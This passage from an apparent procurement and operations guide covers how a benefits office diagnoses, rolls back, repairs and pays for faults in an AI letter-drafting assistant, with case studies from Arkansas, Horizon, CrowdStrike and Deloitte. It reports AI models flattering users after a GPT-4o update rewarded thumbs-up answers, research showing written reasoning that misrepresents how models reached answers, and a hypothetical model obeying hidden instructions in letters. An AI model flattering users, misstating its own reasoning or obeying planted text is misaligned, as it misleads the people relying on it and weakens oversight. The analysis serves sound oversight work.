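The full request shows that the model received only five of the regulation's six pages, and the layoff exception is on page six. On 2 November, the day of the move to the new snapshot, the integrator had also cut the maximum length of each document to save money. With the old maximum restored, none of 30 drafts is wrong. The old snapshot makes the same mistake when it gets only five pages, so going back to it, as the integrator would have done, would not have fixed the problem.

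The tester should then put the shorter maximum back and see whether the fault returns. Otherwise, if the fault went away for some other reason, such as a repair at the host, the longer maximum would look like the fix. Two changes can also cause a fault together. A new snapshot might work with the old prompt, and the old snapshot with a new prompt, while the new snapshot and new prompt fail together. When two layers changed in the same week, it is worth trying all four combinations of old and new.

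Thirty drafts for each of seven layers makes 210 drafts, about half a percent of the month's letters. A caseworker checking only the deadline could read them in under two hours. Getting the seven sets of evidence from several organisations takes longer.

### What logs and version numbers leave out

Once the office knows the cause, it can search the integrator's log for every request since 2 November that contained a shortened document, and find the other people who may have received a wrong letter. It needs the log for this because a model could not reconstruct the list.

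The same search log could easily have misled the office. It correctly recorded that the assistant retrieved the regulation, so a reader might have concluded that the model ignored it. A summary under paragraph (f) of the GSA clause would list the source in the same way. Zava would pull one such summary during the pilot and check what it leaves out. For the benefits office, the summary would have left out the text that reached the model.

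An unchanged model ID can rule out new weights, but not other changes that the host can make under the same name. The log must also record the ID that the host returned, not just the alias that the code requested.

Whoever keeps a log can also change it, so the office should receive its own copy every day. If the letters are too sensitive to store twice, the integrator can instead send a hash, a short code calculated from the whole day's log. Changing even one character in the log would produce a different code, so the office could detect later edits, though not entries the integrator left out from the start.

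### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the model why it refused the payment would probably mislead the office, though it seems the quickest way to investigate. The model would probably reply that the regulation sets a 14-day limit and the woman missed it. That is a fair account of the five pages it had, but the model could not report a page it never received.

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, but this text can misrepresent how they reached the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reviews experiments in which changing the order of multiple-choice options changed up to 36% of a model's answers. The written reasoning never mentioned the order and justified whichever option the model had picked. In other experiments, models made a mistake in the written steps and still reached the correct answer, so the text left out some of the computation behind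 it. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes the same problem in agents, whose written reasoning often justifies a decision after the fact.

The 36% comes from older models. Such planted cues seldom influence newer ones, but that doesn't prove that the newer models' explanations are accurate. Anthropic stopped using a test of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the cues no longer worked, and it had no good replacement.

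*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found evidence that a model's explanations help predict its behavior. A second model was given the first model's answer and explanation, then asked how the first would answer a slightly different question. The explanation improved the predictions for every model in the study. A model's explanation of itself also contained information that an outside observer did not have.

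This makes an explanation a good source of ideas to test. If the assistant gives a claimant's part-time income as the reason for a refusal, the tester can remove the income from the case notes and generate the letter again. If the new letter is still a refusal, the income wasn't the cause. But a result about predictions across many questions cannot establish why a claimant received a particular letter, so the office should never offer the model's explanation as evidence at a hearing.

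### Arkansas: errors that came out in court

Two older cases show what happens when an agency cannot diagnose its own system. Both systems ran on ordinary code, whose faults should have been easier to find than those of a modern language model.

In 2016, Arkansas began using a formula instead of nurses' judgement to decide how many hours of home care to give disabled and elderly people on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. An assessor entered answers about each person, and the formula sorted people into groups with fixed hours. Cuts were often 20% to 50%, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours a week to 32, as Lecher (2018) reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. The nurse who assessed her could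 not explain the result.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people in the programme. Its attorney, Kevin De Liban, made the state explain individual clients' hours, which revealed two mistakes by the software vendor. The vendor had installed a version of the formula that left out diabetes problems. It had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. Lecher wrote that the vendor's president accepted that the cerebral palsy error was the company's fault, but said the company had believed the version that omitted diabetes was correct.

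Those errors explain only some of the cuts. The formula reduced hours for many of the 8,800 people in the programme, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, and most of them would have lost those hours even if the code had been perfect. Lecher also described an assessor who recorded no foot problems for an amputee because the man had no foot. The rule, the data and the code were all faulty, so correcting the vendor's code would have left the other two problems in place.

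On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen banned the use of the formula because the state had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it, not because of any of these errors. The Department of Human Services proposed an emergency rule that week to bring the formula back without notice. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

The department then had no approved way of allocating care. In June a federal official told it that Washington had approved no alternative to the formula and would not accept allocations left to nurses' discretion, according to an email the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette obtained from the court file. The state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt order in April 2019. An office that relies on being able to suspend an assistant should check beforehand that its manual procedure is still lawful.

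Problems continued after the method changed, and three disabled people later sued over reductions and terminations in the same programme, which by then served about 11,000 people. The state agreed in 2023 to pay $460,000 and change its procedures, as Legal Aid of Arkansas reported in *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

### Horizon: a supplier that could change the records

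The UK's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system, in its branches in 1999. ICL Pathway, which became part of Fujitsu, built and ran it. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office made the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, cover it. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

According to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025), some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could produce false data. Subpostmasters could not find this out. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu held that evidence.

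About 550 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs could and did cause false shortfalls in branch accounts, and that the original Horizon system, in use until 2010, was not remotely robust. Its replacement also had serious faults. The first entry in the court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) is a mismatch between receipts and payments that affected about 60 branches in 2010. When Fujitsu and Post Office staff met to discuss it, one repair they considered was for Fujitsu to write a figure directly into branch accounts. Their notes recorded a worry that this would raise questions about tampering.

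For years the Post Office had denied that anyone could alter a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that his team had done so. Torstein Godeseth, Fujitsu's chief architect on the Post Office account and a witness for the Post Office, eventually confirmed much of this. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch data, and that some insertions would look as if the branch had made them. Computer Weekly reported that Godeseth's evidence damaged the Post Office so badly that it nearly disowned him. Fraser had "grave concerns" about the evidence of other Fujitsu employees and sent a file to the director of public prosecutions.

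Fujitsu also kept a Known Error Log, a list of faults and workarounds for its support staff, which was the most useful diagnostic record in the dispute. The Post Office first questioned whether the log existed, then questioned its relevance, then argued that it belonged to Fujitsu. The claimants' expert was able to read it only through the litigation.

Even an accurate record can mislead investigators. In 2012 Horizon reversed a bill payment at the Lepton branch in Yorkshire after a connection failed. The data that Post Office investigators normally used made it look as though the subpostmaster had reversed it. Only fuller data from Fujitsu showed that the system had reversed it.

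The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has gone further than the court on what staff knew. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that the 2010 version of Horizon could show gains and losses that did not exist. He began the hearings assuming that the version in use since 2017 was much more robust, but now thinks that assumption may not be wholly justified. By July 2026 the inquiry had published only its first volume, which deals mainly with the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, so it had yet to publish its detailed findings on who knew what.

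Before signing, the benefits office could ask its integrator for the equivalent records: a list of known faults, updated monthly, and a written statement of who can alter a log or a case record. Each change should carry the name of the person or program that made it. These terms would cost little to meet, and the office would want to know if a bidder refused them.

Green, Donnelly and colleagues, the winning barristers, wrote in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) that the case showed the importance of taking a realistic position backed by careful evidence. An agency cannot do that if its only source of evidence is the supplier whose system is in question.

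### Trade secrets against the right to audit

Suppliers have reasons besides embarrassment to limit access. A host's records of a shared service can contain other customers' requests, and an auditor may later work for a competitor. Searching records takes staff away from other work. Material that a supplier hands over can also be used as evidence against it, so even an honest company has a motive to share as little as possible.

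None of this would have mattered much in the emergency-payment case, because the decisive evidence was a request made up of the woman's letter, a public regulation and instructions the office had helped to write.

Secrecy becomes a serious obstacle at the last two layers, where the office may need to know whether the host changed a filter or the developer changed its serving software. The June draft of the GSA clause excused trade secrets from the documentation duties, Crowell & Moring wrote. Such a broad exemption works badly if the supplier alone decides what counts as a trade secret. EPIC and the Brennan Center for Justice proposed a narrower rule, under which vendors could omit from what they publish only the details strictly necessary to protect a legitimate trade secret. They also suggested that vendors place source code, weights and training parameters with a third party so that independent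 testers could examine them.

For a single fault, a confidential examiner is more practical. The parties would name one in the contract, before any dispute arises. The examiner would sign a confidentiality agreement, read the host's or developer's records, and answer a few agreed questions, such as whether anything that affected these letters changed between 2 and 9 November. The office would get the answers but not the records. The integrator would need the host and the developer to agree, and large companies may refuse. They might accept one examiner for many agencies more readily than a separate audit by each.

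The Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012 to look into subpostmasters' complaints about Horizon. Their interim report in 2013 revealed two bugs that had affected 76 branches. They later complained that the Post Office was withholding documents, and it ended their appointment in 2015. A contract should therefore stop either side from dismissing the examiner without the other's agreement, and list the records the examiner can see.

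An examiner's confidential answer may satisfy the office, but the woman whose payment it refused is entitled to contest the reason. The Houston judge's view was that the company could keep its secret but the district would have to stop using its policy. The office should get permission in advance to disclose the examiner's conclusions at a hearing. It should also be able to justify each refusal from the regulation and the case file, without relying on the assistant.

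If the integrator still cannot or will not supply the records for a fault within, say, ten business days, the contract could treat the fault as the integrator's. The integrator chose the host and can negotiate with it, which the office cannot do, so this rule could apply even where an honest integrator might object that the missing records belong to the host.

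## Patching, rolling back and paying for the fix

In the emergency-payment case, the repair is easy once testing has traced the fault to the shortened documents. The integrator restores the old maximum length, reruns the test letters and makes the change live the same afternoon. Many faults can't be fixed by restoring a setting. For those, the office has to choose between quick remedies that leave the cause in place and slow ones that remove it, and someone has to pay for the work.

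The office can act before it knows the cause. When caseworkers began writing emergency refusals by hand, the wrong refusals stopped before anyone had looked at the documents.

### Remedies in order of speed

The times below are rough estimates for the letter assistant. They assume that the contract lets the office and the integrator make the change without first negotiating a price.

| Remedy | Who can apply it | Time | Side effects | Retest |
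|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer checks, or drafting by hand | Office | An hour | Slower replies; tired checkers miss errors | None, but a second person samples the checked letters |
| Switching off one function | Office, if it has its own switch; otherwise integrator | Same day | A backlog; the sorting step may let some letters through | Send letters of that kind and confirm that no draft comes back |
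| New instruction in the system prompt | Integrator | A day | May change every other kind of reply | Whole test set |
| Corrected documents | Office and integrator | A day | New text may push other passages out of the search results | Letters on that subject and a sample of the rest |
| Earlier snapshot | Integrator, while the host still serves it | Two days, mostly for testing | Old faults return | The same as for an upgrade |
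| Filter that holds back faulty drafts | Integrator | Several days | Holds back some correct drafts too | Drafts already marked right or wrong |
| Fine-tuning (further training on corrected letters) | Integrator or host, with the developer's permission | Weeks | May weaken safety training; the work starts again with each new snapshot | Whole test set and safety tests |
| Retraining the shared model | Developer | Months, if ever | Any answer may change | Full acceptance test |

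A switch is most useful if it turns off only the part of a system that is failing. The GSA clause lets an agency suspend a system at any time, but an office that suspends the whole assistant because of one kind of refusal has to write 1,900 letters a day by hand. If the integrator has built a separate switch for each type of letter, the office loses only the drafts it can't trust. The integrator has to build these switches before anything goes wrong.

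If a corrected document and a new instruction would both work, the document is usually better, because it affects only the letters for which the search retrieves it. The office can also replace the regulation when the law changes, whereas a sentence in the prompt about layoff claimants will stay there until somebody remembers why it was added and removes it.

Filters work well on faults that a program can detect. A filter can hold back any refusal letter with no appeal deadline and send it to a caseworker. It would miss a wrong deadline unless it could calculate the right one from the case record, and it might hold back a good draft that gave the deadline as "three weeks from today". Before relying on the filter, the integrator should run it on a few hundred drafts that caseworkers have already marked, and count both kinds of mistake.

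Quick remedies also tend to become permanent. Texas uses a system run by the consulting firm Deloitte to decide who qualifies for Medicaid and food aid. KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* reports that state workers were using 45 manual workarounds in 2023, one of them nearly 14 years old. Emergency instructions could build up in a letter assistant the same way, until nobody dared delete them. Each instruction should have an owner and a date on which the integrator removes it and reruns the test letters to see whether the assistant still needs it.

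### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

The best-documented rollback of a language model was completed about five days after the faulty update's release, and only the developer could carry it out. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI published the timetable in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

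| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 and Friday 25 | Released the update |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Watched early use, and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving |
| Late on Sunday 27 | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 | Began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Free users had the old version back on the Tuesday, before paying users did, according to The Decoder (2025). OpenAI could change the prompt within hours, but it moved traffic to the old version slowly to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

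OpenAI had tested the update more heavily than most agencies could. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, a decision it later called wrong.

The fault came from several changes combined. OpenAI had adjusted how training used feedback, memory and newer data, and each adjustment looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. An integrator that adds three instructions to a prompt in one week should therefore test all three together, even if each has passed alone.

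An agency whose staff used ChatGPT that weekend could have stopped using it but could not have restored the earlier version. It might not have connected the odd answers with an update. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail. It promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat bad model behaviour as a reason to block a release.

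### When the old version cannot come back

OpenAI still had the previous version and the machines to serve it, but the benefits office may have neither. If the host has retired the snapshot, the office has to choose another remedy from the table.

Sometimes the snapshot is available but the parts around it have changed. The integrator may have rewritten the prompt for the new model, rebuilt the search index and changed the code to handle answers in a new format. If it then restores only the old snapshot, it creates a combination nobody has tested. The simple precaution is to record which snapshot, prompt, filter settings, search index and code version ran together in each working release, and to save and restore them as a set.

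When an office rolls back an AI system, it should still apply current law. In 2022 federal regulators approved Florida's plan to extend Medicaid for new mothers from two months after birth to twelve. A state employee testified that in April 2023 officials found that the eligibility system had "reverted back" to two months. The Deloitte executive in charge of the system disputed this, testifying that it was applying the twelve months and that a separate fault in loading older data might have caused the lost coverage. Whoever was right, an office that restores an earlier release could also restore outdated rules. It should store the regulations separately from the saved release and check the restored release against the current ones.

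An old version may also have a security weakness that the new one fixed. Suppose the old version obeys hidden instructions in a letter about one time in twenty, and the new one almost never does. The office could still go back to the old version for a short time if it limited what an attacker could gain, by letting the assistant draft letters but not change case records and having a caseworker read every draft before it went out. If the assistant has to update records itself, writing the affected letters by hand is safer.

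Rolling back the system does not correct the letters it has already sent. Georgia's eligibility system, also run by Deloitte, miscalculated how much to take back from families who had received too much food or cash aid, and sometimes took a family's whole benefit. Georgia identified the defect on 29 April 2022 and corrected the software in February 2024. The state then needed a separate change request for a mass update to correct existing cases, which may have numbered more than 25,000. An agency should therefore ask the price of both jobs, because a contract to repair the software may not cover correcting the records.

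### The CrowdStrike outage

A faulty update to ordinary software showed how far recovery can lag behind a rollback. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose security software watches computers for signs of attack, sent out a file of new detection rules that made Windows computers crash. The company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the file had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to a Microsoft estimate cited in *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024), a briefing for Congress.

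Computers that connected after 05:27 were safe, but withdrawing the update did not revive those that had already crashed. Some recovered after several restarts, and others needed further steps. It was 29 July before CrowdStrike could report that about 99% of the Windows machines running its software were online again, a level within the normal week-to-week variation.

The US Social Security Administration closed its field offices that Friday, Federal News Network's *Crowdstrike outage* reported, and reopened them on the Monday, according to MeriTalk. In some places, emergency call centres could answer the phone but not use their computers. In Phoenix, for example, the outage hit the police department's computerised dispatch while staff went on answering 911 calls (Congressional Research Service, 2024). They could do this because a person with a phone could still do part of the job. An office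 that has cut its caseworkers because the assistant writes the letters may have no one who can step in when it fails.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the new rules, which required 21 values, and the program, which supplied only 20. Months of testing and several earlier releases did not reveal the mismatch because the rules used in them accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never had to check it. One of the rules sent out on 19 July required that check, and the program tried to read memory it should not have accessed.

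CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind on its main program, but this did not protect them from the outage because the rule files still went to everyone at once. Pinning an AI model to one version has the same limit, since the host can still change its filters. A customer able to delay the rule files by two hours would have escaped the outage, though delaying every file would also delay protection against new attacks. CrowdStrike has since given customers control over when and where they receive these files.

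After the outage, GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) repeated earlier findings that federal agencies sometimes deploy systems without first fixing problems found in testing, and do not always plan for interruptions or test their plans. The benefits office could rehearse twice a year by switching the assistant off for a morning and timing how long it takes to restore the previous release.

### Releasing in stages

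CrowdStrike now sends new rule files to a small group of machines first, waits, checks for problems and then moves to the next group or withdraws the file. The letter assistant could do the same. The new version might draft 5% of the letters for a week, about 95 a day, then 25%, then all of them. The old version would draft the rest, so rolling back would mean changing one setting.

A staged release is good at catching large faults but poor at catching small ones. If the new version returned blank drafts, the office would know within minutes and have about 95 letters to redo instead of 1,900. But a version that gets an extra 1% of letters wrong would produce only about one extra error a day at the 5% stage, which nobody would notice among the usual errors. Only the test letters can find a fault that small before the full release.

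The results also depend on what the office measures. Approval from a trial group helped persuade OpenAI to release its GPT-4o update. If the office asked caseworkers only whether they liked the new drafts, a well-written refusal with no appeal notice might score highly. The office should count missing notices, wrong amounts and blocked letters. It should also pick letters for the trial at random, but leave out emergency refusals until the last stage because mistakes there do the most damage.

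### Agreeing on changes in advance

Every change needs approval, which can take longer than the repair. For medical devices that use AI, a manufacturer might have to submit a new marketing application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before improving a device already on sale. The FDA now lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in a device's original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each, as the law firm Ballard Spahr explains. Ropes & Gray (2024), another law firm, expected the plans to be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

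Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes a plan with three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The benefits office has no regulator to approve such a plan, but it can attach one to the contract and approve it itself.

| Change | Test before release | Approval |
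|---|---|---|
| Replace an expired regulation | Every test letter that depends on it, and 100 others | None; integrator tells the office the same day |
| Add or edit an instruction | Whole test set, with all other pending edits included | Named official, within one working day |
| Restore the previous release | Letters from the past month, checked against current law | None if drafts omit appeal rights; otherwise the named official |
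| Move to a new snapshot | Whole test set, then a staged release | Written consent from the office |

The plan removes the wait for approval but does not oblige anyone to make repairs, so the contract still needs a deadline for fixing faults. It also covers only changes that the parties foresaw. The comparison with the FDA is imperfect because the FDA employs specialists who can judge a manufacturer's test method, while a benefits office might accept whatever method its integrator proposed. An office without its own tester should therefore keep the list of pre-approved changes short.

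### What each day of delay costs

Suppose a new version produces 20 extra wrong replies each working day, about 1% of the letters. A test of 1,000 letters could easily have missed a loss that small. The number of people who receive a wrong reply is:

20 × (working days until the office notices + working days until the repair)

If the office notices the problem on day 10 and restores the old version two days later, 240 people will have received a wrong reply. If the repair has to wait for a 90-day change request, 2,000 people will have.

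If correcting a wrong reply takes half an hour of a caseworker's time at $50 an hour, and one wrong reply in ten leads to a hearing that costs the office $1,000, each wrong reply costs $125 on average. At 20 wrong replies a day, each day of delay costs $2,500.

| Office notices on | Repair takes | Wrong replies | Cost to the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 2 days | 100 | $12,500 |
| Day 10 | Same day | 200 | $25,000 |
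| Day 10 | 2 days | 240 | $30,000 |
| Day 10 | 90 days | 2,000 | $250,000 |

When the repair is quick, most of the damage happens before anyone notices the fault, so the office gains most from better monitoring. When the repair takes 90 days, 1,800 of the 2,000 wrong replies go out after the office knows about the problem. Cutting the repair to ten days would save $200,000, so the office could afford to pay a lot to speed it up.

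It could also protect people in the meantime. Suppose all 20 errors fall among the 100 refusals the office sends each day. If caseworkers spent two extra minutes checking each refusal for only the known mistake, this would cost about $170 a day, and catching nine errors in ten would save $2,250. Writing all 100 letters from scratch, at 15 minutes each, would cost $1,250 a day. That would also save more than it cost, though by a smaller margin.

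These figures leave out claimants' losses. A claimant who wins her appeal usually gets the payment she was owed, but she may have lost her flat by then. An office that weighed only its own costs might decide not to repair a fault that affected few letters, even if each letter cut off somebody's income.

### Paid repairs in state Medicaid systems

Repairs to the computer systems that decide who qualifies for Medicaid sometimes have to wait in a queue. The systems run mostly on written rules, not language models. States own them, and contractors build and operate them. KFF Health News found in 2024 that 25 states had awarded Deloitte such contracts, worth at least $6 billion in total.

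Deloitte charges states for change requests but says it fixes defects for free. Its spokesperson, Karen Walsh, told KFF Health News, "We don't get a change request to fix an issue." The distinction is reasonable in principle, since a contractor should not have to pay for the changes every new law requires. But states and Deloitte do not always agree about which faults are defects, and states have submitted change requests to solve problems that looked like faults to the people they harmed.

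In June 2023 Beverly Likens of Kentucky lost her Medicaid coverage, partly because of an error in the state's system that also blocked her from reapplying online. A lawyer got her coverage back quickly, but the state did not resolve the underlying problem until April 2024, ten months after she lost coverage, when it introduced the first phase of a change request. The request cost $522,455 for more than 3,500 hours of work, or nearly $150 an hour. A state spokesperson said it addressed a "limitation of the system rather than technical issues". Over ten months, the benefits office's fault would have produced more than 4,000 wrong replies.

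The queue forms because contracts limit how many hours of changes a state can buy in a year. Florida sets aside 12,600 hours annually. After advocates sued over notices that did not explain why people were losing coverage, the state asked Deloitte how long it would take to change them, and Deloitte estimated about 28,000 hours. Deloitte later proposed a smaller set of changes that would take 12,000 hours, which would still have used 95% of the year's allowance. In Georgia, Deloitte estimated that 35 change requests from 2023 would take more than 104,000 hours, an average of about 3,000 each.

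New laws delay repairs further. The federal tax and spending law of 2025 requires most states to check whether many adults on Medicaid are working. KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* (2026) puts contractors' estimates for changing the systems in five states at a total of at least $45.6 million. In Iowa, Accenture estimated $7 million in March 2025 for checking work status, then about $20.3 million in July for the law's wider Medicaid provisions. A Vermont official said the law forced the state "to essentially drop everything else we were doing". The states should expect to pay for this new work, but each is buying it from a company that already runs its system.

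A government can become dependent on its contractor early. Michigan's auditor reported in 2010 that the contractor had not passed on the skills the state needed to run its system, and that the contract's cost had grown by $50 million, or 71%. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, published in July 2026, quotes a state spokesperson saying that Michigan can now run the system itself. The investigation also found that a change in January 2025 stopped the system from approving people for a limited family-planning plan before it had considered them for fuller coverage. The state asked Deloitte for the change and said it was "not to correct system errors".

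Deloitte says it makes some changes in a day, is often not the cause of the delay, and can rarely reuse one state's fix in another because each system is custom-built. It told the Florida court that it had not charged for its repair to new mothers' coverage. Tennessee raised its ceiling for change orders from $103.6 million to $417 million in four years, but a state spokesperson said that Tennessee does not pay to fix vendor errors and attributed the increase to modernisation and new federal requirements. KFF Health News used public records, court testimony and interviews about cases that went wrong. These show that some repairs are charged for and some take a long time, but nobody has published the share of change requests that fix the contractor's own mistakes.

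The federal government pays 90% of what a state spends on developing such a system and 75% of what it spends on running one. This makes the systems affordable but gives states less reason to dispute a contractor's charges. If the 75% rate applied to Kentucky's change request, the state would have saved only about $131,000 by proving that Deloitte should have done the work for free.

On 20 October 2026, three Democratic senators asked the agency that oversees Medicaid to set tougher standards for the contractors that run Medicaid systems (CBS News, *Democrats demand tougher standards for companies running Medicaid systems*, 2026). Their report proposes financial penalties, quarterly data on errors, public access to the contracts and independent audits (EconoTimes, *Senate Democrats Seek Medicaid IT Penalties Ahead of 2027 Work Rule*, 2026). Quarterly error data would probably help most, because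 it is hard to penalize a contractor whose error rate nobody publishes.

### Who pays for the repair

Under a typical contract, who pays for a fix depends on how the parties classify the fault. Faults are harder to classify in an AI system than in ordinary software, because a model can produce letters with errors even when every company has done what it promised.

| What went wrong | What the integrator is likely to argue | Term that settles it beforehand |
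|---|---|---|
| Its code prints the wrong date | It is a defect, but the warranty has expired | Free repair of defects for the whole contract |
| The developer retires the snapshot and the new one omits appeal rights | The developer's decision was outside its control | Migration, testing and prompt changes included in the monthly fee |
| Laid-off workers' letters bring more errors | The assistant works as specified | A maximum error rate, measured on current letters |
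| The legislature raises an income limit | It is new work | A yearly allowance of hours at a fixed price |

A warranty is a promise that the system will meet its specification, usually with free repairs for a limited period. It gives the buyer little protection if the specification describes only the parts, such as "an assistant using a leading language model", because an assistant can match that description and still write bad letters. If the specification requires every refusal to state the appeal deadline, a draft without the deadline is a defect whatever caused it. The integrator will reasonably want exceptions for defects caused by documents the office wrote or prompts it edited.

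Change orders cover everything else, and the office should not let an argument over money delay a repair. The contract can require the integrator to immediately repair any fault that harms claimants and let an independent expert decide who pays. If the expert decides that the repair was new work, the office pays at the agreed hourly rate. The standard disputes clause in US federal contracts already requires contractors to keep working while a dispute is pending. The office should also keep part of its yearly hours in reserve, so that changes for a new law in March do not use up the hours needed to repair a fault in October.

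Service levels are measurable targets, and the supplier gives a credit when it misses one. Besides availability, the office should set targets for repair time and for missing appeal notices. It should also check that the credit is large enough to motivate the integrator. If the integrator charged $25,000 a month and gave back 5% for a missed target, the credit would be $1,250, or half the cost of one day's delay in the example above. A busy integrator might prefer to give that credit than meet the target. Many standard contracts make the credit the customer's only remedy, and the office should make sure that its contract does not.

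A liability cap is the most a supplier has to pay if it breaks the contract, often set at one year's fees. The integrator's cap would be $300,000, enough to cover the $250,000 that a 90-day delay cost the office. If the integrator pays the developer four cents a draft for the model, its bill comes to about $19,200 a year, and a developer with the same kind of cap would owe it no more than that. The integrator therefore carries nearly all the risk of a model it can't repair. It may raise its price, demand a lower cap or refuse to bid, and small integrators are the most likely to drop out. One compromise is a lower general cap with a separate, higher one for the cost of correcting wrong notices.

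A cap on a vendor's liability does not affect what the state owes its residents. In August 2024, a federal judge ruled that Tennessee had violated federal law and the Constitution by wrongly ending people's coverage under TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme. He wrote that its system "is flawed, and TennCare knows that it is flawed". Deloitte built the system but was not a defendant.

Insurance matters when the integrator owes more than it can pay. A professional liability policy pays claims against a company for mistakes in its work, but it does not normally pay the company to redo the work, so the integrator usually has to fund the repair. All claims made in a year usually share one limit. A fault in a popular model could lead many of the integrator's customers to claim in the same month, which might use up the limit before the benefits office is paid. Some insurers have also begun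 to exclude losses caused by generative AI. The office should read the exclusions before it signs the contract and again each time the integrator renews the policy, because an insurer can add one partway through a three-year contract.

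## Replacing a model or supplier that cannot be repaired

Insurance can pay for some of the damage a bad system does, but it can't restore a withdrawn model. The benefits office will have to replace part of its assistant if the developer retires the model, if the integrator goes out of business, or if a government order or a contract dispute removes one of the companies. It should get weeks or months of warning before a model is retired, but it may get none in the other cases.

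### How much warning developers give

Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company retires old models because of the "cost and complexity" of keeping them available to the public. The table compares two developers' rules with those of Microsoft's cloud for US government customers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft's government cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
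| Minimum notice | 60 days | Six months for general models, three for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days, with a reminder at 30 |
| Planned life | About a year for most past models | None stated | 18 months from the commercial launch |
| What happens on the date | Requests fail | Requests fail | Standard deployments move to the replacement if it is available in the same region; reserved capacity stops working |
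| Extension | None in the policy | Sometimes, if the customer pays for dedicated capacity | Only if the replacement arrives late, to leave 30 days of overlap |
| Who gets an email | Customers who call the model through Anthropic's own interface | Customers using the model | Owners of subscriptions with the model in use |

Anthropic now gives customers little more than its minimum notice before retiring a model. According to the dates in its *Model deprecations*, customers got 76 to 189 days' notice of the retirements it announced from January to October 2025, but 60 to 62 days in its six announcements since then, which covered seven models. Anthropic also says it has deprecated most models about a year after release, so an office with a three-year contract should expect to change models two or three times.

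OpenAI offers longer notice but doesn't always give it. Its *Deprecations* sets a minimum of six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice. Neither model looks like a specialised variant. A customer complained on the OpenAI Developer Community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

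The same model can have different retirement dates on different hosts. In May 2026, Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 on its government cloud until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI's date. It listed the last version of GPT-4o only until 1 October 2026, more than three months before OpenAI's date. Amazon's main AI service also sets its own dates for Claude. The office needs the date from the host its integrator uses. It should not rely on an email announcing the date, because Anthropic tells customers of cloud platforms to check for themselves.

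According to Microsoft, customers can test a replacement model in its commercial cloud starting about 90 days before the old model retires, but in its government cloud only about 30 days before. If the office's privacy rules keep real letters out of the commercial cloud, it could spend the first 60 days testing there with invented letters. Those tests would reveal broken code and missing appeal notices, but probably not problems with real handwriting or muddled letters.

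OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions of a model on the same day as the model itself, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning through its self-service platform. An office that had paid to train a custom version on its corrected letters could lose it and be unable to rebuild it with OpenAI. The office would still have the letters if its contract entitled it to keep them.

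### The collapse of AllHere

In March 2024 the Los Angeles Unified School District launched Ed, a chatbot that it promoted as a personal assistant for students and their parents. AllHere, a small start-up, had built it under a contract worth up to $6 million over five years. In June AllHere ran short of money and put most of its staff on unpaid leave. The district, which had paid about $3 million by then, turned the chatbot off.

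AllHere went into bankruptcy. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors by exaggerating the company's revenue and customers. A former AllHere engineer alleged that the chatbot had shared students' details with outside companies that didn't need them.

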